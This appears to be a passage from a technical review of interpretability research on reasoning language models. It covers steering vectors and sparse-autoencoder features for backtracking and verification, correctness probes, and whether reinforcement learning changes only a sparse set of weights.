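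The researchers' own checks support only part of this conclusion. Maps of this kind distort distances, so they repeated the analysis with principal components, which measure variation directly. Information about whose turn it is again became less prominent, but the stage of the game remained about as prominent as before.

The middle layers may also be the wrong place to look for the decision. Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the source board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. They also took the table's measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so those measurements would miss any threat the model works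 out in its trace.

### How far the results from small models and short runs reach

Lyu, Du and colleagues, and Nagar and Tan all studied reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about distillation. Most of the models were also small, and small models often fail to present answers as asked, which leaves more room for gains from better formatting. Lyu's pair of 32B models suggests that these gains can almost vanish when the base model already follows the formatting instruction.

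Training length also matters. Du and colleagues' main run lasted 600 steps, whereas "Wait" became frequent in R1-Zero's traces only after about 8,000. A study that stops at step 600 can capture the early period when the model quickly learns the format, but not the habits people usually associate with reasoning models.

The size of R1-Zero's gain also counts against format as the main explanation. Better formatting can only recover correct answers that the grader missed. For format to explain the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, V3-Base would have had to reach the right answer in more than three-quarters of its attempts but present most of those answers badly, which is implausible for competition problems.

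Du and colleagues also saw similar formatting features grow in models of 3B and 7B parameters. Their tests of what those features do were inconclusive at both sizes, so they have causal evidence only for 1.5B models.

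## What happens when backtracking and verification features are altered

Researchers can make a distilled model write "Wait" more or less often by adding one vector to its activations. It is less clear whether the vector controls backtracking itself or only the words that signal it. If it controls backtracking, steering should change how many mistakes the model corrects. Otherwise, the model may write "Wait, let me check", repeat what it just did and keep the same answer.

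Correcting a mistake involves three steps, and a model can do some without the others. Suppose a trace contains "7 × 8 = 54". The model's activations at that point may differ from those for a correct product, which means they carry information about the error. The model may then write a check, such as "Wait, let me verify that". Finally, it may replace 54 with 56 and use the new value from there on. But a model can also write checks out of habit when nothing is wrong, or continue with a wrong value even when its activations carry information about the error.

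### Steering labelled behaviours

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They steered three R1-Distill models, which were distilled but not trained by reinforcement learning: the 8B Llama model and the 1.5B and 14B Qwen models. GPT-4o sorted the sentences in the traces into six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking.

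On 100 of the tasks, five distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, and five comparison models, mostly instruction-tuned, wrote 14.4. The distilled models spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and examples. Both groups spent similar shares on restating the task and on deduction, so Venhoff and colleagues left those two behaviours out of the steering experiment.

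For each remaining behaviour they computed a difference of means, using the token just before a labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage itself. The earlier token matters because the model chooses there what to write next. They then rescaled each vector to the length of the model's average activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how far the vector would shift the next-token probabilities:

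ΔL ≈ uᵀ · ∂L/∂a

where u is the vector, a is the activation, and L measures the change in the probabilities. The estimate peaked in the middle layers, at layer 12 of 32 in the Llama student. They ignored early layers where the vectors closely matched the embeddings of particular tokens, as a precaution against finding a vector for a word.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing raised the share of tokens that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. The results are a chart of these shares and don't include how many answers improved. A sentence that announces a new approach counts as backtracking whether or not the old approach was wrong, so the experiment shows that the vectors can control visible behaviour, but not whether this is useful.

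### Features chosen by nearby words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, did measure accuracy. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, again a model with distillation only. To find features related to reasoning, they compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that are much more common in the traces and that mark hesitation, reflection or a change of direction. They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

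ReasonScoreᵢ = [μ(i, D_R) / Σⱼ μ(j, D_R)] · Hᵢ^0.7 − μ(i, D_other) / Σⱼ μ(j, D_other)

Hᵢ = −(1/log 10) · Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

D_R contains the tokens from two before to three after each occurrence of the ten words, and D_other contains all other tokens. μ(i, D) is the average activation of feature i on D, so each fraction is the feature's share of all activation on that set. pᵢ(r) is the part of the feature's activation that falls near word r. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one.

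Suppose a feature accounts for 0.30% of the activation near the ten words and 0.05% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten, its score is 0.30% − 0.05% = 0.25%. If it is equally active near only two, H is 0.30, H^0.7 is 0.43, and the score drops to 0.30% × 0.43 − 0.05% = 0.08%. If it is active near only "wait", the score is −0.05%. The formula therefore gives higher scores to features that respond to hesitant language in general, and would exclude a feature specific to one kind of correction if that correction always used the same word.

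Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with scores in the top 0.3%, read the passages that activated each one, and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each of the 46 on MATH-500, adding twice the feature's maximum activation. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened traces, on three benchmarks with a majority vote over four attempts. The table shows some of the results, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

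| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying reasoning features makes the model reason longer and answer better. In the table, however, the feature with the largest gain on AIME slightly shortened traces on all three benchmarks, and the feature that most lengthened MATH-500 traces produced some of the smallest gains. If amplifying these features does improve answers, longer reasoning is probably not the reason.

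The accuracy gains are uncertain. The nine features were selected as the best of 46 on MATH-500, so they would score above average on that benchmark even if none of them had any effect. The other two benchmarks were not used in the selection, and steering with any of the six accuracy-raising features in the published table beat the unsteered model on both. But every comparison on a given benchmark uses the same unsteered score, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all six look good. The largest gain on AIME is four problems, from 16 to 20.

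Galichin and colleagues also argue that the features exist only in the reasoning model. They trained a dictionary on the base model and ordinary text, then continued training after switching the text to reasoning traces, the model to the distilled one, or both. They counted a feature as present if the dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They found 4% of the 46 features when they used the base model with reasoning traces, and 51–60% when they used the distilled model with the same kind of traces.

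This difference suggests that distillation changed these directions, but not that it created them. A dictionary trained on the distilled model with ordinary text contained none of the 46 features, even though they came from that model, so a dictionary can evidently lack a feature that the network has. The similarity cut-off is also strict. Ward, Lin and colleagues took backtracking directions from Llama-3.1-8B and from this student, and the two had a similarity of 0.74. A direction that demonstrably works in the student would therefore only just have passed.

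Choosing features by nearby words also invites the objection that Ma and colleagues raised with their token-injection tests, in which most candidate features from this same student responded to words inserted into ordinary text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, object to the method on similar grounds and propose choosing components by their effect on the final answer. Their score resembles the credit assignment in reinforcement learning, but they apply it to activations instead of weights:

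score of component i = Σₜ hₜ,ᵢ · (average of ∂ log p(aₜ) / ∂hₜ,ᵢ) · A

Here hₜ,ᵢ is the component's activation at token t, p(aₜ) is the probability of the token that the model wrote, and A is the attempt's advantage. The average is taken as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. If a feature has activation 2 and each unit raises the log-probability of the next token by 0.1, its score at that token is 2 × 0.1 × 1.29 ≈ 0.26 in a correct attempt with an advantage of 1.29, and −0.15 in a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.77. A feature that promotes "Wait" equally in correct and wrong attempts therefore scores little overall. A high score does not identify a checking mechanism, because a feature that helps with arithmetic may also score highly.

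### Features that promote or suppress "Wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the moment just before the word appears. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-Distill student, using the residual stream after layer 15. They cut the student's traces off immediately before a "wait" and calculated how much each feature contributed to the word's probability:

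mⱼ = M − M(with feature j set to zero)

where M is the total probability of all spellings of "wait". If M is 0.40 and falls to 0.31 without the feature, the feature contributes +0.09. If M rises to 0.46, the feature had been suppressing the word and contributes −0.06. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they used a gradient approximation and kept the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

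The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied, and included some active where a trace restarts from an earlier step, expresses uncertainty or concludes. Many of the suppressing features also looked exclusive to the distilled model. Troitskii and colleagues advise caution about that classification, because the type of loss used to train their crosscoder can make shared features look new.

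Troitskii and colleagues steered with each of the 100 features on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Adding a feature that promotes "wait" often produced "WaitWait…" and little else, while subtracting it made the word disappear. They guessed that such features contribute directly to producing the word, and were unsure whether the features could trigger any particular kind of reasoning. Among the other features, one made the model conclude when added and look for another possibility when subtracted. Others made it return to its first approach or repeatedly write that it did not know.

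They then tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering only the first 100 tokens of each trace. Without steering, the model had solved 81 problems. With the three suppressing features, it solved 79, 81 and 84, and its traces became 21–39% longer. With the promoting feature, it solved only 61, and its traces became 45% longer.

A vector that lowers the chance of "wait" at one position can therefore lengthen the reasoning as a whole, and one that raises that chance can make the model much worse at mathematics. The fall from 81 to 61 is too large to be due to chance, but it may have come from the size of the added vector rather than from excessive backtracking. The vector was one and a half times as long as the activation it was added to, and a random vector of that length might have reduced performance by a similar amount.

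### Steering R1 itself

All these results come from distilled models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained two sparse autoencoders on the full 671B R1, which was trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes features for backtracking and other reasoning behaviours, and two unexpected results from early steering experiments.

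Goodfire found that steering R1 failed when it began at the start of the trace, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Near the end of this opening, Goodfire found tokens with unusually strong activations, which in other models normally occur at the beginning of a response. Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 processes the opening as though it were still part of the prompt, because the phrase was so common in the training traces.

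The second surprise was that, with some features, increasing the steering strength returned R1 to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only at still higher strengths. This happened, for example, with a feature for answering quickly on a prompt about the meaning of life. An ordinary model steered too strongly towards dogs keeps writing about dogs until it becomes incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 detects the disturbance to its activations and corrects for it, much as it backtracks when a line of reasoning fails.

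If that hypothesis is right, R1 has a mechanism for detecting and correcting errors that goes well beyond wording. A simpler possibility is that a very large vector stops having its usual effect, because later layers rescale their input and may respond to a feature only within a certain range. Goodfire had not investigated either effect systematically. Studying R1 alone also cannot show whether reinforcement learning or fine-tuning produced them.

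### Reflection that starts from a single word

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing words or behaviours in advance. Their method, RISE, divides traces into steps at paragraph breaks, records one vector per step, and trains a sparse autoencoder on these vectors alone. They applied it mainly to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 500 mathematics problems and a dictionary of 2,048 directions. After training, they had GPT-5 label the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or other. The directions most active in reflection steps and those most active in backtracking steps formed clusters that overlapped with each other but were separate from the other directions.

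They averaged the directions specific to reflection into one unit vector w and changed how much of it was present at the end of each step:

h′ = h + α · w(wᵀh)

When α is −1, this removes the direction completely. On the 2025 AIME, the average number of reflection steps changed as follows:

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

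Strengthening the direction had a large effect, but removing it left 81% of the reflection in place. The direction is enough to cause reflection, but most of the model's normal reflection does not depend on it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector after the final layer, at the last token of each step, where the residual stream is used only to calculate the next token's probabilities. The vector can therefore change only the first token of the next step, perhaps from a number to "Wait". The unaltered model writes everything that follows, so the extra reflection comes entirely from its response to its own opening words. This makes the distinction between controlling words and controlling behaviour less sharp than it first seems.

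Steering had a stronger effect when it used related directions, also in the last layer, chosen to make the model's next-token predictions more certain. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Either most of the removed steps were not useful, or 30 problems were too few to reveal the harm.

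Cheng and colleagues tested the influence of words more directly in their three 32B models. At points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to backtrack, they inserted a sentence that confidently stated the same answer. This raised the share of continuations that stopped reasoning within 128 tokens by 16 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. A neutral sentence, "So the answer is X", raised it by 6 to 24 points, and adding the confidence direction to a single token raised it by 10 to 26 points. The confident sentence stopped the reasoning more often than the confidence direction did, but the direction was much better at preventing a word like "Wait" from coming next.

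### How a small model recognises the right answer

Verification is easier to study when the researcher knows what the model must compare. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B using only reinforcement learning on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the trained model tries one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. Training had made its traces so uniform that the researchers knew at which token each verdict would appear.

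Linear probes distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones with over 90% accuracy in nearly all layers, and adding a probe's direction to the model's activations could make the model claim to have found a solution when it had not. In the later layers, feed-forward units aligned with these directions promoted words such as "success" or Chinese words for "failed". Switching off the units for success made "this works" less likely, but the phrase usually remained the model's most likely output.

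The target number appears in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues expected attention heads to retrieve it for comparison. They found 33 heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model reached the right value. Most were in the first half of the network. They then ranked these heads by how strongly each head's weights would activate the success units, and switched them off one after another. Switching off three heads in layer 17 was enough to make the model almost always reject correct solutions and keep searching, while removing three random heads did not have this effect. The success units also lost most of their activity, which links them to the layer 17 heads.

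In this model, the internal comparison, the written verdict and the decision to stop or continue all depend on the same few heads. This is much stronger evidence of function than a change in the number of "Waits". But *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that removing a head does not by itself prove a specific role. Every test case was a correct solution, so the model could only go wrong by writing "not", which is also the verdict it writes most often. The experiment therefore shows that the heads help the model recognise a match, but not that they help it notice mistakes. Other settings of the method produced other small sets of heads that worked, so these three are part of a larger circuit.

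The base model could play the game in the same format when given five worked examples in the prompt. Switching off all 33 heads disrupted its verification too, while switching off the three had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened and concentrated a mechanism that pretraining had already built. This evidence fits the redirection view and, unlike most of the internal evidence for it, comes from a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

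Lee and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads. The model first rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Here "Wait" introduces the correction of a real mistake, although the researchers had caused it. They take the recovery as a hint of a larger verification circuit. But their procedure disables heads only where the model is about to write its verdict, so the same heads may have been working again by the time it wrote the correction.

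### Information about correctness that the model may not use

Most problems do not state the answer in advance, so a model needs another way to check its work. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain information about whether an answer is correct. They split traces wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" began a new line of reasoning, had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each part as right or wrong, and trained a small probe on the last layer's activations. Five of the six models were R1-Distill models, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained by both distillation and reinforcement learning.

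For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH benchmark, the probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but those trained on mathematics scored only 0.56–0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe could also predict whether the next answer would be correct well before the model had written it, though less accurately than at the end.

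Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning once the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being correct. This cut token use by 24%, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full traces. Stopping after a fixed number of answers saved a similar number of tokens, but accuracy was much lower. The network therefore contained enough information to stop sooner, but the model kept writing checks.

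Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found a weaker signal of correctness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and suggest that training on long traces strengthens it. But the two models processed different texts. The distilled model's traces contain explicit second calculations and statements of doubt, which may make correctness easier to read from the activations regardless of what the network itself computes.

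A probe that predicts correctness may also pick up how hard a problem is. Models usually get easy problems right, so a probe that detects only difficulty would still score well across a benchmark. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this problem in models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction based on difficulty and other simple signals, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

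Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, went on to ask whether such a signal can fix the errors it reveals. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones. They then tried four ways to use the signal:

- Removing the error direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
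- Choosing the best of 12 attempts by probe score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by three points. Asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it by one.
- Blending in activations from a correct attempt lowered accuracy, to zero in one case.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The first three results support the idea that a model can carry information about an error without correcting it. The fourth is weaker evidence, because activations from another text contain much more than a judgement of correctness, and mixing them in could disrupt any computation.

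There is also little evidence that the conclusion applies to reasoning models, because Yuan and colleagues ran these interventions on ordinary Qwen2.5 models. They state that reinforcement learning does not close the gap, but the only reasoning model they probed was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. For that model, the probe also failed to give wrong attempts higher error scores than correct attempts at the same problem, although only 14 problems allowed this comparison. The probe's AUROC of 0.85 could therefore reflect problem difficulty.

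A result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that a model's use of its confidence signal may depend on how it was trained. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which were trained by both distillation and reinforcement learning, activations further along the confidence direction were correlated with stopping at the proposed answer (0.49 and 0.64). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was only distilled, the correlation was zero. Reinforcement learning may have tied confidence more closely to the decision to stop, but the three models also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

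### Whether extra checks correct more errors

To test whether the vector controls checking or only wording, a researcher could start with partial traces that end in a result already labeled right or wrong. The model would continue each trace many times without steering, with the vector, and with a random vector of the same magnitude. If the vector controls checking, the model should correct more of the wrong results and keep the right ones. If it controls only wording, the model should write "Wait" more often after both right and wrong results, but its answers should hardly change. If it just makes the model more likely to change its answer, both corrections and new mistakes should increase.

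Existing papers cover parts of this test. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) plants errors in the reasoning steps of school-level problems and steers the model towards or away from reflection. The flawed steps come from another source, so this is closer to checking someone else's work than to self-correction. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses repeated continuations from a partial trace to estimate whether the model can still reach the right answer, which would supply the unsteered baseline. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026), steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B reduced uses of "wait" from 9.4 to 7.6 per sample, and 97 of 100 correct cases stayed correct. Because these cases started out correct, they can't show whether steering prevented corrections.

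Cheng and colleagues came closest to the full test. They had found that 84–89% of traces propose only one distinct answer, but propose it about five to nine times, so most rechecking changes nothing. They then selected proposals that could plausibly change: wrong ones where the model had found the right answer in the same trace or another attempt, and right ones where some attempt had ended wrongly. From each they sampled four continuations. Adding up their results for the three models gives these totals:

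| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Towards doubt | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| Towards confidence | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

When Cheng and colleagues steered models towards doubt in the middle of traces, the models proposed an answer nearly five more times on average and wrote about 2,500 more tokens. But this produced only 15 more corrections, and also 15 more mistakes. Steering towards confidence reduced both. These results would be expected if the vector makes a model more likely to change its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

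Assuming all the continuations are independent, the two kinds of steering differ by about 2.8 standard errors in corrections and 2.7 in new mistakes. Neither differs from no steering by as much as two standard errors, so steering towards doubt could have modestly improved error correction without the test detecting it. The totals also count only final answers, so they would not include any slip that steering helped a model correct during a calculation, before it proposed an answer.

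## Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

Unlike steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes one trace, training changes the model's weights. Developers often publish copies of a model from before and after training, so anyone can compare them and count the weights that changed. Early counts suggested that reinforcement learning leaves most weights exactly the same, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. This seems to support the redirection view, which implies that a small change should be enough.

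### The first count

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that differ) / (total number of weights)

If 2 of 10 weights differ, the sparsity is 80%. The compared weights were stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits, and two values counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

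By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged in ten published models, and 86.0% in R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning. The supervised stages examined left only 6–15% unchanged.

Four of the seven algorithms counted here as reinforcement learning, including direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers rather than from the model's own fresh attempts. The 96.0% figure comes from one of these four. The models that learned from fresh attempts ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%.

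Nearly every matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, and only the small normalization layers stayed almost unchanged. The change to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it could affect the output in almost as many independent directions as the matrix allows.

Different runs tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, apparently both with DPO, each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the positions were random.

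Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They repeated the training from the starting model with all other weights frozen. With PRIME, an algorithm that samples fresh attempts and rewards individual steps as well as final answers, the retrained model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the ordinarily trained model. The two models had the same values for 90.5% of their weights.

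Most of that agreement is automatic, because neither run changed the weights outside the chosen set. If about 77% of the weights lay outside it, as in the published PRIME model, the two runs agreed on only about 60% of the weights inside it. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that all the weights match within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that tolerance is wide, because at the learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight needs about 200 typical steps in the same direction to move that far. So the experiment shows that training a fraction of the weights is enough to reach the same accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that training always reaches the same solution.

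### A stricter count

A fixed tolerance is misleading for small weights because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. In the appendix to the first study, Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001. The share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a model trained with PPO, but only from 77.0% to 75.3% in the PRIME model.

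Zhu and colleagues therefore made the tolerance proportional to the weight:

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different neighbouring values in bf16 are always more than 0.39% apart, so weights pass this test only if their stored values are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%. Some of the comparisons share a starting point:

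| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning (ProRL) | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |

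The 1.5B models are the clearest example among this report's main model families. DeepSeek's distillation changed almost every weight, while five later reinforcement learning runs on the resulting student left between 36% and 54% of the weights unchanged. The two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base are also useful to compare because they had similar mathematics scores. The methods therefore do differ in existing models, though by less than the first count implied. ProRL, which trained for more than 3,000 steps, changed most of the weights.

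Even the stricter figures depend on how the change is measured. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the older tolerance of 0.00001 and found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, where Zhu and colleagues had found 53.8%. That tolerance can hide changes only in weights below about 0.002, because larger bf16 values are more than 0.00001 apart. Such small weights are probably too rare to explain a gap of 24 percentage points, so the two groups may also have converted the published files differently.

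### How an update disappears in rounding

The weights that stay the same do receive updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five chat models of 0.5B to 7B parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored bf16 values did not change. (This is the figure for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the counts for whole training runs.)

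The explanation lies in how bf16 spaces its numbers. Between any two neighbouring powers of two, it has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.01 lies between 1/128 and 1/64, where the values are about 0.00006 apart. To change the stored value, an update has to move the weight past the halfway point to the next one. Miahi and Belilovsky use a simple approximation for this distance, the size of the weight divided by 256:

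0.01 / 256 ≈ 0.00004

The learning rate was 0.000003. Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small. A single step is therefore lost in rounding, and the stored weight changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction, or 10 if we use the exact halfway distance of about 0.00003.

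At this learning rate, the approximation predicts that a typical step will disappear for any weight above about 0.0008, and 95–98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

The optimizer usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which is precise enough to accumulate small updates. The model computes with a copy rounded to bf16, where a weight changes only once the accumulated updates are large enough to round it to a different value. A weight that looks unchanged after training may therefore have changed in the 32-bit copy.

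Whether a weight visibly changes depends on how consistently training pushes it in one direction, as well as on the size of the steps. Over 400 steps, a weight that always moved the same way by 0.000003 would move 0.0012, about 20 times the spacing between stored values at 0.01. If the direction of each step were random, the expected distance would be √400 × 0.000003, or 0.00006, about one spacing.

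Two tests support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit weights, though performance did not improve. Most of the weights first counted as unchanged had therefore changed by too little for the storage format to record.

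### The three-gate theory

Rounding explains why small changes vanish, but not why the remaining changes occur in similar places across runs. Zhu and colleagues explain both with their three-gate theory.

The first gate limits the size of each step, because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and uses clipping or a KL penalty. If one step changes the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, the size of the weight change is at most about

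√(2K / μ)

where μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights being changed. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 1, the limit is 0.02.

The second gate concerns where the step goes. One can write any weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 components, each with one input direction and one output direction. The strengths of these components are the matrix's singular values, and the strongest components define its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates from reinforcement learning avoid the principal directions, because changing them would disturb the model's behaviour too much. They use a standard theorem to limit how far the principal directions can rotate:

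sin(angle) ≤ (size of the weight change) / (gap between singular values)

The gap is the difference in strength between the weakest principal component and the strongest remaining one. If the gap is 2 and the weight change is 0.02, the principal directions rotate by at most about 0.6 degrees.

The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides updates that are too small and makes the rest look like a sparse pattern.

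The mathematics supports only part of the theory. The rotation limit depends only on the size of the weight change, so it would also apply to a supervised step of the same size. It explains why small steps preserve the principal directions, but not why reinforcement learning updates would avoid them. The limits also apply only to a single step, and training takes thousands of steps.

The case for steering therefore rests on experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did, including in the two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base. It also changed fewer of the "principal weights", those that contribute most to the strongest components, than expected by chance, and more of the weights close to zero. But rounding alone would produce some of this pattern, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored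 value changes, and the principal weights are likely to be larger than average.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rearranged parts of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They shuffled the attention heads in one layer and rotated the coordinates inside the heads in two layers. After training, the positions of the changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap stayed high in other layers. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure guides the updates. However, moving a head also moves any changes that training would make to it, so the shuffled layer would have lost its overlap under almost any explanation. Rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and therefore which ones can visibly change. The experiment does rule out the idea that training favours fixed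 positions in a matrix regardless of what is stored there.

A test with frozen weights is more informative. Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while allowing only some weights to change. After 320 steps, the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Weights allowed to change | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
| The half with the most principal weights | 53.8% |
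| The other half | 55.4% |
| Non-principal or small weights, 74% of the total | 56.2% |
| A random 74% | 55.3% |

The order fits the theory and was similar after 500 steps. But the differences are small, and training only the supposedly wrong half of the weights still came within four points of full training. Reinforcement learning may tend to change certain weights but work nearly as well when it can't change them.

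### Learning rate, data and optimizer

The comparisons so far don't isolate the effect of the training signal. DeepSeek used a learning rate thirty times higher for distillation than for reinforcement learning, which would by itself make many more weight changes large enough to register. A fair comparison would run supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of steps used for reinforcement learning.

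The nearest evidence suggests that both the data and the step size matter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even supervised fine-tuning left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own filtered answers. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from GRPO only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. But some of these comparisons use models from different projects, whose learning rates may differ along with the data.

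Supervised fine-tuning can also be fairly sparse with other data. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, one model fine-tuned on mathematics from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning kept only 46.5%. The ranges for the two methods overlap, so the share of changed weights is not a reliable way to tell which method produced a model.

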